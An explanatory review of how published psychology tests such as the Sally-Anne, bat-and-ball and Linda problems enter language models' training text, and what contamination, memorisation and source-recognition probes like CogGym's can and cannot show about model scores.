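# Published psychology tests in language model training text: what models remember and what their scores can show

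## What does it mean for a language model to have seen a psychology test?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include published psychology tests. The correct answer often appears on the same page as the test, along with a report of how people usually respond. Researchers now give many of these tests to the models to find out whether they can, for example, reason about other people's beliefs or resist a tempting wrong answer. A high score is ambiguous because the model may have the ability being tested or may be repeating something from its training.

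To train a language model, a developer feeds it a passage with the continuation hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Software compares those probabilities with the actual continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that continuation slightly more probable next time. This happens trillions of times. The passages come from web pages, books, papers and other writing, which together make up the model's *training text*. It includes scientific papers because developers want models that can handle technical questions, and because papers are plentiful and often free to download. Psychology tests come with the journals and textbooks that describe them.

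When researchers write that a model has "seen" a test, they mean that the test was in its training text. Developers usually then train the model further on example tasks, a stage called fine-tuning, and a test can enter there too. Ivanova (2023) noted in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* that OpenAI had not disclosed what its fine-tuning data contained.

### From answers to abilities

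A cognitive test is a set of questions or tasks, called *items*, from which a psychologist infers an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account of that inference, calls such an ability a *construct*, meaning "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

That assumption needs evidence, and their main example shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. This correlation alone doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test could instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. So the psychologist collects more evidence. The anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible if scores also correlate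 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and are higher in patients with a diagnosed anxiety state than in other people. Finding almost no relation between scores and social class or career aims would count against the ambition interpretation.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability, or other attribute, that the test's designers want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl saw the task as stating how much validity a test has for a given purpose, and they did not think a single significant correlation was enough to do that.

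### Sally, the bat and Linda

Three items come up again and again in the research on language models.

In a study published in 1985, the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used dolls to act out the Sally-Anne story for children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. To pass a *false-belief test* like this one, the child must say what a character believes when the character lacks information that the child has. In the study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis passed, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children. Leslie (1994) put the usual age of success at about four. Psychologists treat a pass as evidence of *theory of mind*, the ability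 to work out what others believe, want or intend.

The second item is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball. It is five cents, because if the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05. The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) made this one of three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of what Frederick describes as the ability or disposition to reflect on a question and resist the first response that comes to mind. Of 3,428 people who took the test, most of them university students, 33% got no question right and 17% got all three.

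Frederick had good evidence that the trap works as described. On paper tests, people often crossed out 10 and wrote 5, but never crossed out 5 and wrote 10. People also did far better on a question with the same structure but no tempting wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12 cents.) So the item seems to measure something besides arithmetic skill.

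Linda is the invention of Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be the more probable one. In general a conjunction, a statement that two things are both true, can never be more probable than either part:

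P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Yet 85% of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia picked the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this error because they judge how closely Linda resembles each description and report that as a probability. Training in statistics reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. On a version with rating scales, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller".

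In the Sally-Anne test, the correct answer is also the one nearly every adult gives. But for the bat-and-ball and Linda problems, the literature contains two famous answers, the correct one and the common mistake, usually with an explanation of why people make it. A model trained on that literature could produce either. Answering "five cents" might look like reflection and answering "feminist bank teller" might look like a human bias, but the model could have learned both answers from the same textbook chapter.

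### Why researchers gave these tests to models

People began giving psychology tests to language models in large part because it was convenient. Psychologists have always relied heavily on verbal tests, and Ivanova observes that until recently only humans could use language flexibly enough to take them. Once chatbots could take them too, anyone with a browser could run a "cognitive test" on a machine. In an early and much-discussed study, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a series of classic psychology experiments.

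Researchers also had scientific reasons to give models psychology tests. The usual way to evaluate a model is a benchmark, a large set of questions with an answer key. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argued in *Machine Psychology* that experiments modelled on those in psychology could go beyond a performance figure and expose patterns in how models behave. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *CogGym* and add that an answer key rarely captures biases, graded judgments or differences between individuals, which are much of what cognitive science studies. They also mention that if a model responded enough like people do, researchers could try out an experiment on it before recruiting participants. They collected 258 experiments and ran them on 50 models. However, all of the experiments came from published papers, which are the kind of text developers collect to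 train models.

### When the test-taker has read the literature

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training text. The material can be the exact wording of an item, its answer, the typical human results or a lecture on what the item is for. The last three may matter as much as the wording. Ivanova advises researchers to check whether developers trained the model directly on the kind of task in the test and whether the training text included the test's own items; in the worst case, both are true.

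A test that models have not seen can also enter their training text later, as it becomes well known. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test built on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", where the reader has to say what is too small. They wanted the items to be "Google-proof", meaning absent from text online. The test had fewer than 300 items, all written by hand, and Ivanova reports that they are now freely available on the web.

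Contamination matters because inferring ability from answers assumes that the test-taker has not studied the test. Psychologists worried about this long before computers could take tests. Cronbach and Meehl discuss pupils whose teachers coach them for a test of intellectual functioning, using a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. The test is still valid if the coaching also improves the pupils' intellectual work in school, but it has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching raises only their scores.

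That distinction applies fairly well to language models. A model trained on thousands of stories about mistaken beliefs might have memorized the answer "basket". It might also have learned something general about how beliefs depend on what a person has witnessed, as children presumably do from stories. Contamination adds a rival explanation for a score, much as academic ambition was a rival to anxiety in the sweating example. Researchers have to rule that explanation out, but contamination alone does not make the score worthless.

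A psychology test that works on people needs separate evidence that it works on a new kind of test-taker, such as a language model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate this in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* with the mirror test for self-recognition. Psychologists put a red dot on a child's or an animal's forehead and watch whether it touches its own forehead or the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) makes a similar point about psychological tasks in general, which rest on unstated assumptions that may fail for machines, and lists contamination among the specific concerns.

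How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the right answer for every pair of numbers in the table, which is enough for someone who only needs those products, but it isn't evidence that a machine has learned to multiply. Most of the interesting claims about models are about how they reach their answers. People go from saying that a model passes the Sally-Anne test to saying that it can attribute false beliefs, and then to saying that it has theory of mind. Each step implies that the model would succeed on cases that nobody has tested.

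Human participants may also have seen a test before. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, warned that many people in the usual subject pools had already met the bat-and-ball test, and set out to create more questions. A psychologist can ask participants whether they recognise a question and recruit others who don't. But if a model saw the question in training, running it again doesn't provide a new participant, because every copy has the same training history.

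### Exposure, memory and the source of the answer

"The model has seen the test" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A model has been exposed to a test item if the item, or writing about it, appeared in the model's training text. Any model trained on a broad sample of the web has almost certainly been exposed to the Sally-Anne story, while no model has been exposed to an item that a researcher wrote last week and showed to nobody. Most published experiments fall between these two cases, and developers seldom release the training text for others to search.

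A model may remember very little of a test that appeared in its training text. A passage that occurs once among trillions of words changes the parameters only slightly, but the model may reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs thousands of times. Evidence that a model remembers a test has to come from the model itself, such as whether it can complete an item from the first few words or name the study the item came from (source recognition).

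Whether memory produced the answer is the hardest of the three questions, because a model can have the text of the bat-and-ball question stored and still work out the price. One way to find out is to change the numbers. If the bat and ball cost $1.30 together and the difference is still $1.00, the ball costs 15 cents, and a model that replies "five cents" is almost certainly repeating the published answer. A reply of "15 cents" rules out that kind of repetition, but the model may still have learned a procedure from the many worked solutions online. As with coaching, whether that should count against the model depends on how widely the procedure works beyond bat-and-ball problems.

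## How do published experiments get into training text, and what do models learn from them?

Most companies keep their training text secret, but a few groups have published theirs. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open collection of about 800 gigabytes that combines web pages, books, and papers from PubMed Central. PubMed Central is a free archive of biomedical research that also holds a good deal of psychology.

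### The routes

A well-known item enters the training text many times because later authors reprint it to explain their own work. The bat-and-ball question is in Frederick's 2005 paper and in *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), which compares people and language models on riddles. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) includes it along with new variants. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), a preprint about the design of a small language model, includes it among sample prompts of varying difficulty and notes what psychologists use it for.

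Textbooks and popular books cover the same experiments. Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* includes both the Linda problem and the bat-and-ball problem. Wikipedia has articles on the Sally-Anne test, the Cognitive Reflection Test and the conjunction fallacy.

Published experiments also get into training text through informal discussion. *GPT-ing, fast and slow* (2022), a blog post, presents classic judgement problems with GPT-3's answers. One problem describes a town with two hospitals, where about 45 babies are born each day in the larger and about 15 in the smaller. It tests whether people realise that small samples vary more. In forums and comment threads, people who disagree about such results often post their own stories with a chatbot's reply underneath.

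Researchers also publish their test materials so that others can repeat a study. Kosinski (2023) put the false-belief tasks from *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* in a public repository. This is good scientific practice, but it means that later models can be trained on test items that were not in earlier models' training text.

Benchmarks such as CogGym make copying even easier, because they put questions and answers side by side in a clean file. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists ways that benchmark material can enter training data: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions. Even careful developers can include test questions by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks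 Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from a logic-puzzle benchmark that the Olmo team had used to evaluate the model. The team has since fixed the error.

Critics of language models also add test questions to the text available for training. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis posted the results of 157 tests from August 2020, with the model's answers, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) reprints a whole set of questions from an earlier paper, "Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong", and documents how models responded. Such papers help readers who want to know where models fail, but they also put the failed questions, often with explanations of the mistakes, into text that the next developer will collect for training.

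### Training away

A test of a closed model can reach the developer before it is published, because the researcher has to send each question to the company's servers, and the company may keep it. After a failure comes to light, someone could update the model on the particular cases it got wrong without changing how it works out its answers. Hu and colleagues call this *training away*.

In the multiplication comparison, this would mean adding each pair of numbers the program got wrong to its stored table. The score would keep rising without the program ever learning to multiply.

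Hu and colleagues point out that writing new items, the usual remedy for contamination, doesn't solve the problem here, because models can be trained on the new items too. They also note that training away can make a single model appear to improve over time, while other contamination makes newer models look better than older ones. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change.

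It is hard to say how often this happens. Hu and colleagues argue from what a company could do with a closed model but don't document a case. An early suspicion appears in *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog. Its author had asked GPT-3 about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets and received confident nonsense, including a story about tweets that brought business to North Korea. When the author repeated the question later, GPT-3 answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The author also retried some prompts that Marcus and Davis had used. Someone at OpenAI might have corrected those answers by hand, but a generally better model would have looked much the same from outside. A later model could also have learned from the failed questions, which were already on the web.

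### Five things to learn from one question

A model trained on all these pages could learn five different things about the bat-and-ball question:

- its wording, which begins "A bat and a ball cost";
- the correct answer, five cents;
- the answer people typically give, ten cents;
- the scoring rule, by which five cents earns a point and ten cents doesn't (some researchers also record ten cents separately, as the "intuitive" error);
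- the name of the test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, and its interpretation as a measure of reflection.

*Decoding Stumpers* has nearly all of this in one box and the paragraph after it: the question, the tempting answer, the equation and its solution, the reference to Frederick, and an interpretation in terms of System 1 and System 2, common shorthand for fast intuitive and slow deliberate thinking. Other pages have only some of it. A forum thread may give the question and the answer but not the name of the test, while a review article may discuss how people do on the problem without printing it.

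A model doesn't need to remember either answer to benefit. Having learned the test's name and purpose could be enough to identify the question as a trick.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), Han, Song and colleagues tried to measure some of these kinds of knowledge separately. They tested 21 models on four questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. Questionnaires have fixed wording and scoring rules, though no correct answers. On some items, agreement lowers the score.

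To test memory for wording, the researchers removed the most informative word from each item, for example "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. The models got 39% of these words right on average. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 40%, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 79%. The researchers also gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the item's text, and scored how close the reply was in meaning to the original. The average similarity was 0.31. A plain definition of the trait each item measures scored 0.32, so the typical model did no better than someone who knew roughly what the questionnaire was about. GPT-5 scored 0.56.

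The models did far better at naming the trait each item measures. They averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five personality traits would give about 0.2. Han and colleagues count this as memorization too. That seems too strong, because someone who knows what "extraversion" means could match "reserved" to it without ever having seen the questionnaire. The same objection applies to their finding that the best models could choose responses to hit a target score almost exactly. The missing-word results are better evidence of memory. The personality and values questionnaires showed more contamination overall than the other two, which Han and colleagues think is because they appear more widely online and are used more in research on language models.

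### Why filters miss so much

Developers try to remove test items before training. The standard method is to look for *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive words or word pieces, that occur both in a benchmark and in a training document. *K2-Horizon* describes a filter that looks for matching 8-grams, gives more weight to rare ones, and requires a closer match for short items. The developers scanned all their data for 208 benchmarks and found few matches, at most 0.026% of the documents in any source.

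Small changes in wording can defeat this kind of filter. In Frederick's version, the bat and ball cost "$1.10 in total" and the bat costs "$1.00 more"; in *Decoding Stumpers* these become "1.10 dollars in total" and "1 dollar more". The two versions share at most ten words in a row, "more than the ball. How much does the ball cost". A filter that requires eight matching words in a row would flag the second version, but one that requires thirteen, as GPT-3's did, would miss it.

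Larger changes defeat both. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* includes a question about a rice cooker and a food processor that cost $200 together, where the food processor costs $40 more. It shares its algebra with the bat-and-ball problem but hardly any of its wording. A description can give away the answer with even less overlap, as in "most people say ten cents, but the ball costs five". Translation removes almost all the overlap, and it is becoming a bigger issue as developers produce training text by machine translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents such a collection in 36 languages, warns that text matching can miss translated test items that still inflate scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and records of discussions may also remain after the original questions are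 gone.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for *semantic duplicates*, training examples worded differently from a test item but similar enough in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted the data into numerical representations of meaning, retrieved the closest matches to each test item, and had another language model judge whether the matches were real. Every problem in one programming benchmark had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the problems in a harder one. The researchers then ran standard filters on the duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% on the harder benchmark and 0.6% on the other.

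These were programming problems, so the percentages don't carry over to psychology. Psychology items are, if anything, more likely to get past a filter, because researchers often paraphrase and summarise them, and a filter only removes text that matches its list. The Sally-Anne story, for example, would be removed only if somebody had copied it into one of the listed benchmarks. Developers also wouldn't normally want to delete every description of a famous experiment, since users ask about them.

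Some filters compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two models from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one that shortlists similar texts and has a language model check each pair. It removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data it searched, and these examples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. But the developers applied the filter to data for the later stages of training, a much smaller set than the web text and papers used first.

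Spiesberger and colleagues also found that a model can learn to do well on one kind of problem, which is more than memorizing single answers but less than gaining a general ability. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those items and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy did not change on a different set of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because the model was already scoring close to chance on them before this training. If the same thing happens with false-belief stories, a model could become good at stories built like Sally-Anne without becoming good at reasoning about beliefs.

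### Repetition

Training on a passage once changes a model only slightly, and later training on other text partly undoes that change. Models therefore best remember passages that recur during training.

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages from books with a name removed and asked for the name. The models had memorized a wide range of copyrighted books, and they were more accurate on books whose passages appeared more often on the web. They also did much better on other tasks about books they had memorized. Chang and colleagues worried that this would mislead scholars who use such models to study literature, because results for famous books would not hold for obscure ones. Psychologists have the same problem with famous experiments. But the study is correlational, and people also tend to summarize and review the books they quote often, so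 some of the advantage may come from that discussion rather than from the book's own text.

In a later experiment, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) trained models from scratch and inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training text. They chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so any difference in memory had to come from the number of copies and not from how simple or well known the text was. Memory depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole collection. Models remembered a text less well when its copies were among 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) than when the same number of copies were among 100 billion. Models also forgot texts that appeared only early in training.

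Commercial models train on far more text than this. Wei and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the size of their larger collection. If the number of copies needed grew in proportion to the amount of text, 256 copies in their experiment would correspond to about 7,700 in Llama 3's training text. The real number is probably lower for large models, since *FictionalQA* (2025), in a review of earlier studies, reports that larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which reduces memorization. But this does little to stop models memorizing the bat-and-ball question, because a hundred different papers that each quote it are not duplicates of one another. Those papers are also scattered throughout the training text, so the model encounters the question repeatedly during training.

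Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the classic test items occur in training text, even for the open collections, where it should be possible. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for exact searches of web-scale text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports how often certain stock phrases occur in two open collections, one of 383 billion tokens and one of 2.6 trillion. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes a search for 1,267 items from WinoGrande, a large successor to Levesque's trophy-and-suitcase test. The closest work in psychology is *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), which checked whether passages from studies of reading speed had leaked into training text and concluded that leakage did not explain its results. But those were ordinary passages with no answers to remember. A count of the bat-and-ball question would have to allow for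 "$1.00", "$1" and "1 dollar", and it would still miss every paraphrase.

### Marcus and Davis's objection

The argument about false-belief tests began before most of this evidence existed. In February 2023 Kosinski reported that recent GPT models could pass them, and Marcus and Davis responded the same month with a post called "How Not to Test GPT-3". According to Gilson's *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (2023), Marcus and Davis suggested that the training text had included articles about theory-of-mind tests and that GPT "may have memorized the answer[s]".

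They were almost certainly right about the training text, given how widely the Sally-Anne story has been retold. According to Gilson, Kosinski replied that he had customised his tests so that the models would be unfamiliar with them. That is a good answer to the charge that GPT was reproducing a published story word for word, but a weaker one to the possibility that GPT had learned the usual structure of such stories, because a new story about a mislabelled bag has the same structure as the old one about a sweet box full of pencils.

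But exposure alone does not show copying either. Earlier GPT models were presumably trained on much of the same literature, and they did badly on Kosinski's stories. This doesn't rule out copying, because the later models may have remembered more of their training text. To show copying, Marcus and Davis would have needed a test like the one with altered bat-and-ball prices, in which a model gives the published answer to a story where that answer is wrong.

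## Can models name the paper a test came from?

Anyone who suspects that a model has memorized a test can ask it which paper the test came from. This takes a minute and can be done even when the model's training text is secret. Models sometimes give the full title with the right authors and year, but it is less clear what a correct answer means for the model's score. To find out, researchers have to ask about many tests and compare the model's scores on the ones it recognizes with its scores on the rest.

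### The CogGym probe

Wu and colleagues ran such a check on 175 of the experiments in CogGym, 92 in text and 83 with still images, from 59 papers. For each experiment, they gave the models the instructions, the questions and up to 40 example trials, after removing the title, the authors' names, the institution and all human data. The models had no web access and one attempt per experiment. They had to name the paper, its authors and its year, describe any formal model (a mathematical or computational account of how people reach their answers) that the paper tested, and rate their confidence.

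| Model | Exact titles, of 175 | Correlation between title similarity and fit | p-value | Average fit (R²), text / images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 (16.6%) | 0.108 | 0.184 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 (10.3%) | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 (2.9%) | 0.101 | 0.227 | 0.55 / 0.45 |

Google's two Gemini models did far better than the others. Proprietary models named 3.26% of the titles on average, but none except the two Gemini models named more than five. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.11%, or about one title for every five models.

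An exact title is a strict standard, so Wu and colleagues also calculated how similar each answer was to the real title. The *edit distance* d between two titles is the smallest number of single-character changes (adding, deleting or replacing a character) that turns one into the other. The score is

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

Identical titles score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the number of changes grows.

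For example, CogGym includes a 2016 paper by Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi called "A large dataset of generalization patterns in the number game". The title has 61 characters, including spaces. If a model answers "Generalization patterns in the number game", it leaves out the first 19 characters, so d = 19 and the similarity is 1 − 19/61 = 0.69. If the model gives the full title but writes "word game" instead of "number game", it names a paper that doesn't exist. But turning "word" into "number" takes only six changes, so the similarity is 1 − 6/61 = 0.90. Because the score measures spelling, an invented title can score higher than a correct but shortened one.

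The remaining columns of the table show *model-human fit*, or how closely a model's answers follow the pattern of human answers. For each experiment, Wu and colleagues correlated the model's average answers with people's and squared the result to get R². A value of 1 means the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with the human ones. If models were copying human results from papers they remembered, fit should be higher on experiments where the model came closer to the right title. The correlation between fit and closeness to the title was slightly positive for all three models, but not statistically significant for any of them. Wu and colleagues concluded that recognition alone does not seem to affect fit.

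### How much the null result rules out

That conclusion goes a little further than the data, because a non-significant correlation is compatible with a range of values, including zero.

The range depends on how many experiments entered the calculation. A correlation of 0.108 with a p-value of 0.184 implies about 150. The usual method converts r to z = arctanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), takes 1.96 standard errors either side, and converts back:

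- z = arctanh(0.108) = 0.108
- standard error = 1/√147 = 0.082
- 95% interval for z = 0.108 ± 0.162, or −0.053 to 0.270
- 95% interval for r = −0.05 to 0.26

The intervals for the other two models also end near r = 0.26, which rules out a strong relationship. Even at that value, title similarity would account for only about 7% of the variation in fit across experiments (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

But that could still hide a sizeable benefit on the few experiments the model recognised. As a rough illustration, treat recognition as all or nothing, with 29 experiments recognised and 146 not. A correlation of 0.26 would then mean a gap between the two groups of

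0.26 / √(0.166 × 0.834) = 0.70 standard deviations

Judging by the standard errors that Wu and colleagues report, the standard deviation of R² across experiments is about 0.28. So the recognised experiments could have an R² about 0.20 higher than the others, which would seriously distort the results for anyone studying one of them. The effect on the benchmark as a whole would be small, because taking 0.20 off a sixth of the experiments would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's average by about 0.03.

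Comparing the models supports this. Gemini 3 Flash named more than three times as many papers as Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus had a slightly better fit on text. (Flash did better on images, where differences in how well the models see probably matter more.)

The real interval is probably wider than −0.05 to 0.26, because the calculation treats experiments as independent. There were about three experiments per paper, and a model that recognises one will often recognise the others. At the extreme, if each paper counts only once, the sample size is 59 and the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35. The spelling-based score also adds noise, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The models tend to do well and badly on the same experiments, so the three small positive correlations are not three separate pieces of evidence.

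A bigger limitation is that most CogGym experiments are specialist studies with no answer key. Only 11 of the 258 come with an accuracy figure. In the number game, for example, people see a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 participants thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, giving the reason that all the numbers are odd. Neither answer is wrong, so remembering the paper would help a model match people better only if it had learned how many participants said yes to each number. Researchers usually put such figures in a data file rather than in the article.

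The bat-and-ball problem is different because its answer appears on the same page of training text, so a model that recognises the problem can also recall the answer. CogGym's null result is therefore weak evidence about the famous puzzles, where memory is most likely to help.

*EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, is closer to a test with right answers. Each item describes a setting, a treatment and an outcome from a published study, and the model must predict the direction of the effect. The researchers took 68 items from different papers, half in economics and half in finance, and asked 19 models to identify the sources without searching. Closed models gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 22.7% of the papers on average, and open models did so for 0.6%. Models were not consistently more accurate on papers they could identify, and no correlation remained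 significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Each of these correlations is weak evidence on its own. With 68 items, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero is about ±0.24. GPT-4o mini got all three details right for only one paper (1.5%), so its correlation of 0.105 depends on that one result.

Wan and Zhu (2026) found a similar result in the natural sciences. In *TwinLab-Bench*, models designed laboratory experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 out of 100 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 whose source it did not recognise.

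### Naming a paper and knowing its result

Recognition might not help, partly because a model can know of a paper without knowing what it found. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies in psychology, economics and political science. They worried that the models might simply remember the results, so in a separate test they gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper's reference and main claim, without the data, asked what it remembered, and told it not to guess.

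Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the values it recalled came within 0.20 of the published value in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. When it had the data, its own analysis came within 0.05 of the published value for 24% of the studies that gave a usable estimate, so it was not getting those figures from memory.

This is a demanding test of memory, and many psychology tests require much less. To imitate people on the Linda problem, a model only needs to know which answer most of them choose, not the exact percentage. Holtdirk and colleagues also warn that even if a model can't recall any numbers from a study, having seen it could help the model in less obvious ways, such as understanding the question or writing suitable analysis code.

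A model can recognise a test, explain the correct principle and still give the wrong answer. In *Machine vs. human, who makes a better judgment on innovation?*, Du (2023) gave GPT-4 the Linda problem with a third option, that Linda is a member of the NRA, the American gun-rights organisation. GPT-4 answered that the feminist bank teller "is the most probable option" because it fits the description. It then identified the question as an example of the conjunction fallacy and explained that "bank teller" alone should be more probable.

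Du counted this as a correct answer. That seems generous, since GPT-4 chose the option that defines the fallacy and never changed its choice. Only its explanation would justify marking the answer correct. The order of the reply may partly explain the contradiction. A language model writes its text in sequence, and GPT-4 stated its choice before mentioning the fallacy, so it couldn't use the explanation to make the choice, though it could have corrected itself afterward.

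Many later models write out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning can mention the research behind a test. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models pairs of short stories about events that lasted equally long and asked which event felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening at home either doing household tasks or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. Psychologists have found that over long periods, empty time feels longer than busy time. Of 1,000 samples of reasoning from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, 386 referred to psychological research or a named theory. Most of these references were general and didn't cite a particular paper.

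Bao and Srikumar generated these new stories from templates, so Qwen3-32B was drawing on what it had learned about the subject, not on a memory of the items. A researcher who searched the reasoning for phrases such as "studies show" and counted every match as contamination would mistake knowledge of the subject for memory of the items.

It is also unclear whether the appeals to research changed the answers. The smaller Qwen3-8B made no such appeals in its reasoning, but its choices did not differ systematically from those of Qwen3-32B. The larger model may have been justifying answers it would have given anyway. The two models differ in other ways too, so a better test would compare the same model's answers with and without the references to research.

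GPT-4 brought up the research in its reply, and Qwen did so in its reasoning, both without being asked. These cases are more relevant to test scores than the CogGym probe, where models were asked for the source in a separate request. In the benchmark itself, the instructions described the model as a participant in an experiment. A model that can name a paper when asked may not make the connection when answering as a participant.

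### What a citation shows

An exact title is good evidence that the model has learned something about the paper, because a long title is hard to guess. But the model may not have learned the test, because hundreds of other papers list a well-known paper's title in their references, and they usually describe its finding in a sentence without including any of the test materials.

Other parts of a citation are easier to guess. In *EconCausal*, GPT-4o mini named the right journal for 19.1% of the papers but the right title for only 8.8% and an author for 7.4%. Economics and finance have few leading journals, so a model that knows the field can often guess the right one. A model can guess authors in psychology in a similar way. A few laboratories have studied certain questions for decades, so a model could connect a story about blame or mistaken beliefs with one of them without having seen the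 particular study. The CogGym probe's instructions encouraged such guesses by telling models to work from the structure of the task to a paper they remembered. The materials may also have retained some clues, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their anonymisation.

Wrong citations are harder to interpret. Models sometimes invent references that look real, with plausible authors and years. Under the CogGym instructions, a model was supposed to give its best guess when unsure, but never invent a citation. A model that follows the first instruction more closely will offer more titles, and some will be right. So part of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29 titles and Claude Opus 4.7's five may come from willingness to guess rather than better memory. It would help to know how many wrong titles each model gave with high confidence.

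The kind of mistake a model makes also matters. If it names another real paper from the same laboratory, it has learned about the research area and may have learned what the laboratory usually finds. An entirely invented title is much weaker evidence of such learning. Neither mistake shows that the test was missing from the training text.

A model's failure to name any source is even weaker evidence that the test was absent from its training text. A model that learned the bat-and-ball question from forum posts that don't name the test could answer it correctly without being able to name its source. *EconCausal* likewise notes that a model that cannot identify an economics paper may still have learned its findings.

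A simple calculation shows how little a missing citation tells us. Assume that descriptions of 90% of CogGym's 175 experiments were in Gemini 3.1 Pro's training text, and that the model never produces an exact title by luck. It named 16.6% of the papers. Among the experiments it did not name, the share in its training text would be

(90 − 16.6) / (100 − 16.6) = 88%

So a researcher who is 90% sure that the model has been exposed to an experiment should still be 88% sure after the model fails to name the paper. For Claude Opus 4.7, which named 2.9% of the papers, the researcher should still be about 90% sure.

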